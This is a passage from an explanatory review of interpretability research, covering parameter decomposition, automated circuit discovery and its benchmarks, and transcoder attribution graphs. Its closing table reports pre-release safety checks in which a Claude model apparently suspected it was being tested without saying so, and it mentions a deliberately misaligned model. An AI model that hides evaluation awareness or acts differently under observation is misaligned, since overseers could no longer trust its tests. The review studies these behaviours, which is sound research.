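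*Adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD) uses an optimiser during training to adjust the removals to do as much damage as possible, and trains the parts to withstand them. It also keeps SPD's random removals, which help training get started. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversarial search, they could find removals that made the reconstruction worse than random.

But an unlimited adversary would be too strict a test. The nudges in the example could be ordinary interference, which is harmless unless someone selects all the ones with the same sign. In evaluation, the adversary therefore has to use the same removals for every passage in a batch, so it can exploit flaws that affect many inputs but not the accidental noise in a single one. How much robustness a decomposition needs is still an open question.

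VPD also measures simplicity differently. Some rank-one parts seemed to have two unrelated functions, depending on whether the input pointed along the part's direction or against it. VPD's penalty is slightly higher for one part active half the time than for two parts each active a quarter of the time, which favors splitting such parts.

### A four-layer language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embedding table. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one parts, which they call subcomponents. Only about 10,000 were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token.

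The table compares the model's loss when it runs with different selections of parts. The last column gives the share of the original training computation that the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Parts in use | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, others reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
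| Parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping just the needed parts raises the loss by only 0.23, but the original model had already reached that higher loss after an eighth of its training, so the short description misses much of what the model learned later. The supposedly removable parts also affect the output, since leaving them partly on gives a better result than switching them off.

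In the harsher adversarial test, Bushnaq and colleagues used the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions, to measure how far the output probabilities moved from the original. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. A model that ignored the text and gave every token the same probability would score at most about 11. The researchers say the decomposition is less robust than they would like.

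Adversarial removal still gave a more accurate picture of individual predictions than ordinary ablation. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicted a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. A search that switched off all the other parts found 14 that were together enough to make this prediction. The prediction failed completely when an adversary chose which of the other parts to leave on, so the 14 parts were a very incomplete account of how the model made it.

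A larger set of parts, selected with the adversary, included some from the second attention layer. Removing those second-layer parts from the original model cut the probability of the bracket to 0.015. When every part outside the set was switched off, removing the second-layer parts made no difference and the probability stayed close to 1. Someone relying on that ablation would have concluded that the second attention layer was irrelevant.

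One query part and one key part in the second layer together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query part reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query parts had little effect. An analysis that treated each head as a unit would have split this mechanism into pieces.

### Comparison with transcoders

The closest alternatives to VPD are *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the same activations. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four multilayer perceptrons with either transcoders or VPD's active parts. For a given number of active units, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did, with all three ways of counting those units.

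The comparison somewhat favored VPD, which trains its parts to reproduce the model's final output, close to what the comparison measured. Ordinary transcoders learn to reproduce each layer separately. When both methods were trained on the same objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, though it held up better than the transcoders when the test objective differed from the training objective.

To compare how coherent the units were, the researchers gave a language model several texts that activated a unit and one that did not, and asked it to identify the one that did not. VPD's units scored about as well as those of ordinary transcoders, provided the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

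The best evidence for VPD is that it showed little feature splitting when given more parts. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original number, and VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time. The number of active transcoder units grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. VPD's stable count removes one arbitrary choice that affects every sparse autoencoder, the size of the dictionary, but it does not prove that the parts are the model's true mechanisms.

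### Editing the weights by hand

If a part performs one function, changing it should change that function and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues found a part in the third layer that was active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They replaced the direction it writes to with the direction for the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

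Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA, a conventional training method that learns a small correction to a weight matrix from examples. Both produced the surprised faces, but LoRA trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects, near emoticons and in other text. With only ten examples, LoRA still had fewer side effects near emoticons but more elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues call the case cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model had a few specialised parts. The comparison suggests that hand edits may be useful when training examples are scarce, but it is not yet a reason to prefer them.

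### Reaching larger models by relaxing the requirements

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) proposed a version that scales more easily, *activation-supported parameter decomposition* (ASPD). An encoder like that of a sparse autoencoder finds features in the activations, and each feature switches one rank-one part of a weight matrix on or off. The parts learn to reproduce that matrix's output, so the training signal does not have to pass through the later layers.

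They tested it on one matrix in each of three models, the largest of which was Qwen-3-8B. The table gives scores on a similar intruder test, where guessing would score 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder, treated as a decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

VPD was close to guessing on the two larger models. Its edits were also poorly targeted. When Cao and colleagues removed the Qwen parts that most affected a chosen feature, VPD's edits were 0.9 times as well targeted as removing random parts, compared with 6.7 times for ASPD. These results are discouraging, but they come from a rival team, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn that deeper models may need a longer adversarial search, so a better-tuned VPD might do better. For now, they are the only evidence here on VPD in models of this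 size.

ASPD drops two of the four requirements: its loss does not require the parts to add up to the weights or to withstand removal in any combination. Its success therefore does not show that all four can hold in a large model. Cao and colleagues tried adding terms for the missing requirements and found mixed or negative effects. Those requirements were the reason to expect the parts to be real mechanisms rather than convenient imitations. The transcoder's score on Qwen also suggests that much of the benefit comes from learning features in the activations, which raises the same doubts as sparse autoencoders.

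### The distance still to cover

The four-layer language model had about 280 times as many decomposed weights as the regression network. A model with a trillion parameters would be about 15,000 times larger than that language model. ASPD has been applied to a model with 8 billion parameters, but it decomposed only one matrix. The largest model in which Cao and colleagues decomposed all the weight matrices in the layers was GPT-2 small, where they split 72 matrices into 442,368 parts.

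Computation is one obstacle to scaling VPD. Judging by its published dimensions, the network that predicts importance has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the language model under study. Bushnaq and colleagues list better importance networks, stronger adversarial searches and more efficient code as priorities for scaling.

Other obstacles would remain even with unlimited computation. There is no general measure of how simple a part is, and rank is only a substitute. A mechanism may need several rank-one parts, but the current grouping method misses mechanisms whose parts act at different positions in the text. The diagrams of influence between parts do not show how the parts combine inside the nonlinear neurons, so they do not yet describe the algorithm. Researchers also traced the paper's few circuits by hand, and a frontier model would require automation.

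Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a large model only on the texts that matter to a particular investigation, which would take less compute. But this would bring back the problem that Christensen and Smith met with their two sentences. The narrower the set of texts, the more easily the unused parts can reproduce the model's behavior without reflecting how the model produces it.

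## Circuit discovery: from known circuits to language models without an answer key

Bushnaq and colleagues traced their circuits by hand. Circuit discovery methods automate the search for the circuit behind a given task, usually in an ordinary model whose units are attention heads and multilayer perceptrons. When the true circuit is unknown, researchers can check only whether the circuit a method finds reproduces the model's behaviour, and very different circuits can pass that test.

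### Patching two paths

Most of these methods build on *activation patching*, which compares two prompts. In a task called *indirect object identification*, for example, the clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The corrupted prompt uses other names, so "Mary" no longer fits. Researchers run the model on both prompts and save the activations. They then rerun it on the clean prompt, but replace one component's activation with its value from the corrupted prompt. The drop in the score for "Mary" measures how much that component matters.

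Suppose two components, A and B, each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If the score is 3A + B, it is 4 on the clean prompt. Patching A lowers it by 3 and patching B lowers it by 1, and these effects add up to the whole score.

Now suppose the score is 4 × min(1, A + B), so that either component is enough. Patching A or B alone leaves the score at 4, but patching both lowers it to 0. Someone who tested one component at a time would conclude that neither matters. This can happen in practice because language models can contain backup components. One remedy is to reverse the test by starting from the corrupted run and restoring one component. Restoring either A or B raises the score from 0 to 4. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe the original direction as a test of whether a component is necessary and the reverse as a test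 of whether it is sufficient.

Patching needs a separate run for every component or connection, and by their count a language model with 410 million parameters has 80,581 connections. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. As Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the estimate for each connection is

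(clean activation − corrupted activation) × slope of the score at the clean activations

For 3A + B, the slopes are 3 and 1, so the estimates are exact. In the redundant example, the score stops rising at 1, and A + B equals 2 on the clean prompt, so the slope there is zero and EAP misses both components.

A variant called EAP-IG (IG stands for *integrated gradients*) averages the slope over points between the corrupted and clean activations. As A + B rises from 0 to 2, the slope is 4 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 2. Each component gets an estimate of 2, and the two estimates add up to the correct total.

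ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) uses no slopes. It tries removing connections one at a time and drops each one whose removal changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. In the redundant example, if ACDC tries A first, it drops A and then has to keep B. In the other order it keeps A. Both answers look perfect on the usual measure of faithfulness,

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the score, G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else patched, and ∅ is the model with everything patched. Each one-component circuit gets (4 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 1, although it leaves out half of the mechanism.

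The score also depends on what replaces the removed activations, which can be zeros, averages or values from another prompt. Seth and colleagues cite work showing that changing this choice alone can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

### Building models with known circuits

Tracr, a tool introduced in 2023, compiles programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to computations that attention heads and multilayer perceptrons can perform. One program outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", which is a small regression task. The compiler assigns each step to a component, so the circuit is known exactly.

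Compiled transformers are very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition. A method could do well on them by exploiting the zeros. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained *semi-synthetic* models, which have a known circuit but weights more like those of an ordinary model. Their InterpBench collection has 86 of these models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified circuit for indirect object identification.

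To make such a model, they assign each step of the compiled circuit to a component of a new transformer and leave the other components spare. They run both models on one input, replace the activations of a matched pair of components with their values on a second input, and train the new model to give the same output as the compiled one. They also swap the activations of spare components and penalise any change in the output.

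The penalty on spare components makes the circuit trustworthy. Without it, a model that should compute 3x + 2 could do so in one component while two spare ones add x and subtract it again. The output would be correct, and swaps on the main component would have the right effect, even though the spare components were also computing something. When Gupta and colleagues trained without the penalty, spare components did affect the output.

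They kept training with the penalty until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on validation data. The weights they examined were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained model. The known circuits may still not be fully accurate, because spare components did affect the output when their activations were set to zero. They suggest that either the circuits are slightly wrong or setting activations to zero is an unreliable test, as many researchers believe.

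### Which methods recovered the circuits

Gupta and colleagues tested ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and two versions of *subnetwork probing* on 16 of the models. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that keeps as little of the model as possible, and the two versions mask either components or connections. They scored each method by how well it ranked true connections above false ones.

ACDC and EAP-IG performed best, with no significant difference between them. Subnetwork probing applied to connections did nearly as well, and plain EAP did poorly. ACDC beat subnetwork probing applied to components in about 74% of pairwise comparisons, a difference that an earlier study with fewer tasks had not detected.

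EAP's failure may be due more to the models than to the method. Gupta and colleagues found very small slopes in their models, possibly because they had trained them until every swap worked perfectly. Small slopes also make EAP fail in the redundant example, and EAP-IG gets around this problem. Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on it will not give faithful results on large models. The small slopes weaken that argument, because a method might fail on InterpBench for a reason that does not apply to language models.

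A newer approach uses the answer keys for training. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, trained a neural network on 25 models with known circuits and tested it on 16 others. Its median score was 0.946, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network can account for interactions between connections, which matter because the effect of one path can depend on another that enters the same component. However, a control version without the links between connections scored 0.926, so most of the network's success didn't depend on those links. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to semi-synthetic models. This limit matters for transfer because a method trained on such models could also learn their quirks.

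### Whether the ranking carries over

The main benchmark for language models is *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), which scores a method by the faithfulness of its circuits over a range of sizes. *MIB* compared methods on four tasks and five models and found that attribution methods (such as EAP-IG) and methods that train a mask were best at finding circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues instead compared methods on a copying task in the Pythia family of language models, measuring how often the model still gave the right answer when it kept only the selected connections.

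| Test | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| InterpBench, 16 semi-synthetic models | Recovery of the true connections | ACDC and EAP-IG best; EAP poor |
| MIB, five models | Faithfulness over many circuit sizes | Attribution and mask training best; a version of EAP-IG has the highest average |
| Copying task, Pythia models from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters | Accuracy with circuits of equal size | ACDC 0.88–0.96; EAP-IG 0.02–0.15 |

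The evidence that method rankings transfer is mixed. EAP-IG did well on InterpBench and again on MIB. It tied with ACDC on InterpBench, but on the copying task it needed two to five times as many connections as ACDC to recover even half of the Pythia models' accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that because EAP-IG scores each connection separately, its top-ranked connections may not join up into a working path. The three tests also measure different things, and only InterpBench measures correctness.

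MIB has a second track for methods that look for a particular variable inside a model's activations. The best method in that track was supervised, and latents from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on MIB, reports that combining several discovery methods improved results, as did discarding components whose effects were unstable. Both improvements suggest that a single run of a single method is very noisy.

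### Consistent or specific, but not both

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits in language models are *consistent*, with mostly the same parts appearing for every example of a task, and *specific*, so that removing a circuit damages its task more than others. They studied six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They also followed circuits during training in a sixth model, with 1 billion parameters.

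For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the most important 10% of the model's parts. The task's circuit consisted of the parts selected for at least half of the prompts. They did this once with attention heads and whole perceptrons as the parts and once with individual neurons, using both EAP-IG and a related method, RelP. In the table, reuse is the median share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses from removing its own circuit than from removing another task's.

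| Measure | Heads and perceptrons | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and perceptrons were consistent but hardly task-specific. For most tasks, removing a circuit hurt performance more than removing the same number and type of components at random, so the circuit's components matter, but they matter for almost every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were perceptrons. Addition was an exception. Removing the components found only in its circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

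Neuron circuits had the opposite problem. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, latents from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons, which suggests they are not a good compromise.

One explanation is superposition, since two tasks that use different features in the same perceptron will both need that perceptron. Li and Subramani also suggest that models may reuse general-purpose machinery, in which case the shared components are a finding and not a failure of the method. The effect of the choice of method is harder to explain. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23 (shared parts divided by all the parts in either circuit), while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

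### Many circuits for one mechanism

In the redundant example, ACDC could keep either A or B. Bayat Makou and colleagues found something similar in language models. Their copying task gives the model a sequence such as W X Y Z, then some unrelated words, then W X Y, and the model has to predict Z. They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

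The circuits for rare and common words differed, but this does not necessarily mean that the model copies them by different mechanisms. In the largest model, three extractions within the same frequency band also produced different circuits, with only 21–27% of the connections appearing in all three. These circuits worked almost equally well on one another's test data.

The researchers then added the connections that ACDC had selected for only one band to the core shared by all five conditions. These connections helped the other bands 81–97% as much as the band they came from. In all but the smallest model, the connections selected in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

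The one sign of a real difference came from the largest model, where circuits from the rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on common words, but circuits from the more common bands reached only 72% on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Their tests did detect separate mechanisms in small transformers trained to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, which makes the negative result on Pythia more convincing. Still, the circuits did not distinguish between positions in the text or between features inside a component, so the mechanisms could differ at those levels.

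A common circuit test hides much of this. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if at least one of them is in the circuit. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the shared core's accuracy by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections in the circuit.

### Several mechanisms in one circuit

A single circuit can also combine separate mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B with a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. The circuit found for addition alone had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box questions, and the one found for the box questions alone scored 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks seem to use different mechanisms. The single circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions,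 at least as good as the separate circuits on their own tasks. Nearly all of its connections were also in at least one of the separate circuits. High faithfulness is therefore not evidence that a circuit is a single mechanism.

Rai and colleagues then compared circuits for variants of the same task, such as two-person and three-person versions of the sentence about Mary and John, in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. In 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, each circuit worked on the other variant's prompts. Only one circuit did in 86 pairs, and neither did in seven. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

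These results fit with those on copying, because in both studies the informative test was whether a circuit worked on other prompts. The overlap between two circuits poorly predicted whether they would work on each other's prompts. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that succeeded in both. Circuits for different bands in the largest Pythia model overlapped by only 0.37, yet mostly worked on each other's prompts.

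Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for them, then finding a circuit for each group. The method separated the variants in all seven of the clearest cases. For the other pairs, its circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt. It uses a single run, without a corrupted prompt, to find which earlier components caused each attention head to attend where it did. The circuits for indirect object identification fell into two groups by name order in GPT-2, but grouped by wording in Pythia-160M. One GPT-2 head copied the right name in both orders. When that name came second, the head used a signal from earlier heads that marked it as the second item of a pair, and when it came first, the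 head used more general cues.

This shows how a list of components can stay the same while the mechanism changes. However, Bayat Makou and colleagues note that Franco's team did not test whether a circuit from one group works on prompts from another. The method also does not trace what caused a perceptron's output. Language models both wrote and graded the descriptions of the signals, and the share with a reliable description was 63% in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three.

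### A theoretical warning from brackets

All these methods trace how components affect one another or the output. A simpler approach is to infer what the model does from one attention pattern or weight matrix. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, showed that this can mislead even on a tiny task.

The task is to continue a string of brackets correctly. For example, the only closing bracket that can come right after "[" is "]". Correctly matched strings form a *Dyck language*, which is *bounded* if the brackets can only nest to a limited depth. The obvious solution is to keep a stack of open brackets, so one might expect an attention head to focus on the last bracket still open.

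Wen and colleagues analysed transformers with two layers, trained on squared error, whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. They proved that such a model can predict perfectly at every length only if, in the second attention layer,

contribution of an opening bracket + contribution of its closing bracket = 0

for every matched pair. The proof inserts more and more copies of a matched pair into the string. If a pair left anything behind, its copies would eventually drown out the information about which bracket is still open. The theorem assumes that every bracket contributes something to the attention output. Wen and colleagues also proved that the condition is sufficient for a suitable choice of first layer, if the final perceptron is large enough.

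Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including equal attention to every token. In a string with balanced round brackets and one square bracket, equal attention makes the round brackets cancel, leaving only the square one. A researcher looking at this pattern would see no trace of the task, although the model solves it.

To test whether training finds the many possible solutions, Wen and colleagues also trained small two-layer models from 40 random starting points, using the usual loss for language models. The models were at least 97% accurate on strings like those in training, but their attention patterns differed from one another by an average of 2.20, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When the researchers fixed the first layer in one of the forms the theory assumes, the difference fell to 0.24. These results don't show that the models had learned the general rule, since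 their accuracy was far from perfect on strings about 16 times longer.

A second theorem shows that a single weight matrix may not be enough to identify the function a model computes. One can prune a sufficiently large random transformer to imitate any given smaller one, and can do so for two different targets while keeping any one chosen matrix the same in both pruned models. This theorem, too, shows only that such models can exist, not that training produces them.

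The warning applies to interpretations based on a single attention map or weight matrix. Like the split between the Clock and Pizza algorithms, it weakens the case that findings transfer from one model to another. It does not rule out activation patching, which measures effects on the output, or parameter decomposition, which must account for all of a network's weights. Wen and colleagues write that their results do not contradict circuit-level explanations of particular models.

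## What else changes with scale

Most of the obstacles described so far appear even in very small networks. Two-layer bracket models can have misleading attention patterns, and superposition can occur with only five features in two dimensions. Frontier models add difficulties because of their depth, the number of concepts they represent and the compute needed to study them. Anthropic's researchers encountered many of these difficulties when they applied interpretability methods to Claude models in 2025 and 2026. Other groups have tried changing the model to suit the method.

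### Features spread over several layers

Since every layer adds to the residual stream, several layers in a row can contribute to the same feature. A dictionary trained on one layer captures only part of this, and training a separate dictionary for every layer produces many copies of what looks like the same feature. The problem is limited in networks with one to three layers because a feature can be spread across only a few layers.

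Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, dealt with it by training a *cross-layer transcoder*. It differs from an ordinary transcoder in that a unit can write to its own layer and to every later one. If r(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the active units and the predicted output are

u(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) r(ℓ))

f̂(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) u(1) + D(2→ℓ) u(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) u(ℓ)

where E and D are learned tables of weights. Training adds up the reconstruction error over the layers and, as in a sparse autoencoder, penalises active units.

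Counting the steps between the prompt and the answer is one way to measure the benefit of cross-layer transcoders. Given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven steps in which every unit represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer version replaced that chain with units in the first layer. It also shortened the average path in an analogy about capitals from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

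The shorter path may not be the one the model takes. Suppose a model computes x from the prompt in one layer and y from x in a later layer, writing each with length 1. Two units that copy these steps incur a total penalty of about 2. A single early unit that writes both incurs only about √2 (1.41), because the penalty depends on the combined length of everything a unit writes. So if x and y always occur together in the training data, training favours the single unit, and y appears to come straight from the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk. In the analogy, units for Copenhagen and Denmark seemed to reinforce each other from layer to layer, and the cross-layer version hid this.

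### Components that compensate for one another

Backup components may become active only after an ablation and can hide its effect. Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the score of the correct answer, and a later head adds 2 only when the first head's contribution is missing. Removing the first head lowers the score by just 1. If the researcher also holds the later head at its normal output, the score falls by 3, which shows that the later head had made up two-thirds of the loss. An ablation can affect only later components, so a deep model has many more opportunities for this compensation than a one-layer network.

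A large model can also use several mechanisms at once, without any of them being a backup. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. They found one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. Ameisen and colleagues often saw such parallel mechanisms. They argue that a mechanism can matter even if the model could get the right answer without it, so a test of necessity alone is too strict. It is less clear how much compensation increases with size when depth stays the same.

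### The cost of a complete dictionary

A dictionary for a toy model needs one entry for each feature the researcher built in. A language model represents many rare concepts, and the dictionary needs enough examples of each to learn an entry for it. If a concept occurs once in every 100 million tokens, a dictionary trained on a billion tokens will see only ten examples. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts generally required larger dictionaries, and that as the compute budget grew, the best number of entries grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps.

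Cross-layer transcoders take especially large amounts of compute to train because the average unit in a model with L layers writes to about L/2 of them. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the training time on one H100 GPU for transcoders of two of Google's open Gemma 2 models. For the 2-billion-parameter model, a transcoder with 2 million units trained on a billion tokens would take about 210 hours. For the 9-billion-parameter model, one with 5 million units trained on 3 billion tokens would take about 3,844 hours, or 18 times as long.

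These estimates imply that the transcoders are much larger than the models they explain. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the smaller transcoder would have roughly 63 billion parameters and the larger one 380 billion, or around 25 and 40 times as many as their respective language models. Even at that size, neither transcoder's dictionary would be complete.

### Why the same error can mean different things

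To test a dictionary, researchers often replace the language model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measure how much the loss rises. The same rise can mean that the reconstructions miss much more structure in a stronger model, because each further improvement in loss takes more compute.

A simple scaling curve illustrates this. Suppose that no model can get its loss below 1.5, and that the part above 1.5 halves with every hundredfold increase in training compute. If that part is r and the reconstructions raise it by Δ, the degraded model performs like one trained with

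(r / (r + Δ))^6.6

of the original compute. The table applies this to two imaginary models. "Loss recovered" is a common score that compares the rise in loss with the rise from destroying the layer completely, which I set here at a final loss of 12 for both models.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Loss with reconstructions | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Loss recovered | 98% | 98% |
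| Compute of an equally weak model | 53% | 11% |

Both dictionaries recover 98% of the loss, but the stronger model has lost the benefit of almost nine-tenths of its training compute. Measures of changes in the output probabilities have the same weakness. A strong model could lose most of its specialised mechanisms and still predict common words well.

In 2024, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and expressed its reconstruction error as an equivalent loss of training compute. When the reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. By the same measure, the parameter decomposition of a four-layer language model looked much less complete than its small rise in loss suggested. This conversion requires a reliable scaling curve and doesn't show which abilities were lost. The degraded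 model may also fail in different ways from a weaker, intact model with the same loss.

Reconstruction errors are just as hard to compare across models. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million units and a normalised error of about 11.5%. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million units and an error of 21.7%. The larger model was harder to reconstruct, but these percentages do not measure how much of either model's computation is missing.

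### Attribution graphs and their approximations

As models grow, researchers also replace exact quantities with estimates, as they did to compute influence in a 52-billion-parameter model. Circuit tracing involves a similar compromise. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku averages 235 active units per token, or about 4,700 for a 20-token prompt. Ablating every pair to look for compensation would take 11 million runs.

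Ameisen and colleagues instead build an *attribution graph* for each prompt. They replace the perceptrons with the transcoder and hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values on that prompt. They then add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original. With these parts fixed, the influence of one unit on another is simply

activity of the earlier unit × weight of the connection

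and a unit's total input is the sum of these influences. The last step is to remove the less important parts of the graph, which typically cuts the number of units tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.

The error terms ensure that the graph reproduces the model's output exactly, so the match is not evidence that the mechanism is right. Without the error terms, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the model itself in only half of the test cases, which excluded easy predictions.

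Ablations in the original model are a better test. The influence of one unit on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first unit. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the original model and in the version that the graph represents. The effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but they diverged considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries, which reconstruct activations better, were slightly worse at predicting the direction of these effects and much worse at predicting their size.

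On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the units they had labelled as Texas and activated those they had labelled as California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, because the geography is known independently and the result is visible in the output. It does not show that the graph includes every important path. Some other agreements between the graph and the experiments were guaranteed, because the procedure held activations fixed up to the layer of the intervention.

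Lindsey and colleagues estimate that, in their own judgement, the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published mainly successes. In one, the model wrote a rhyming couplet, and units for its last word, "rabbit", were active before the model began the second line. They found units for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

Many failures come from holding attention fixed. Given a sentence that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. The likely reason is an induction head, one of the best-understood mechanisms in small transformers, so the graph would miss a finding from small models that had transferred. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later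 extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features. Neuronpedia, an interpretability platform, reports that researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have replicated and extended the original method.

### Too many explanations to read

Labelling the 30 million units in Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder at one minute each would take a person 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. Language models therefore write most of the labels and also grade them. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* extends this automation to whole attribution graphs, but only for short factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B.

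Arithmetic provides a rare chance to check labels exactly. Ameisen and colleagues ran Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each unit was active. The plots showed that several labels based on ordinary text were wrong. For example, they had labeled one unit as responding to sums ending in 5, but it responds to adding a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9. They expect the problem to be much worse for fuzzier concepts such as refusal.

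The corrected units showed that Haiku adds with many rules of thumb in parallel, some tracking the approximate size of the answer and others its last digit. This supports the rules-of-thumb account of addition, although the two kinds of rule also resemble the slow and fast waves of the helix account.

### Explanations in plain language

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with text. They trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in a few short paragraphs, and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. This training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, whether or not they are true. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which kept the descriptions readable.

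After training, the autoencoders explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations, but their descriptions often contained false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme and claims that recurred at several tokens were more accurate. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as reconstruction improved.

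Anthropic used the method in safety checks before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The table shows how far independent evidence supports the main findings, including one from a separate experiment with a deliberately misaligned model.

| Reading of the activations | Independent evidence | Still unverified |
|---|---|---|
| An early Opus 4.6 answered in Russian because it took an English-speaking user for a Russian | Researchers found training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers | How much those examples contributed to each case |
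| Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's wrong answer, 492, because it had already worked out 491 | An attribution graph showed the earlier calculation | Whether references to deception in the descriptions meant anything |
| Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested but did not say so | The measure changed as expected when researchers altered the prompts or activations | What the model believed, and how strongly |
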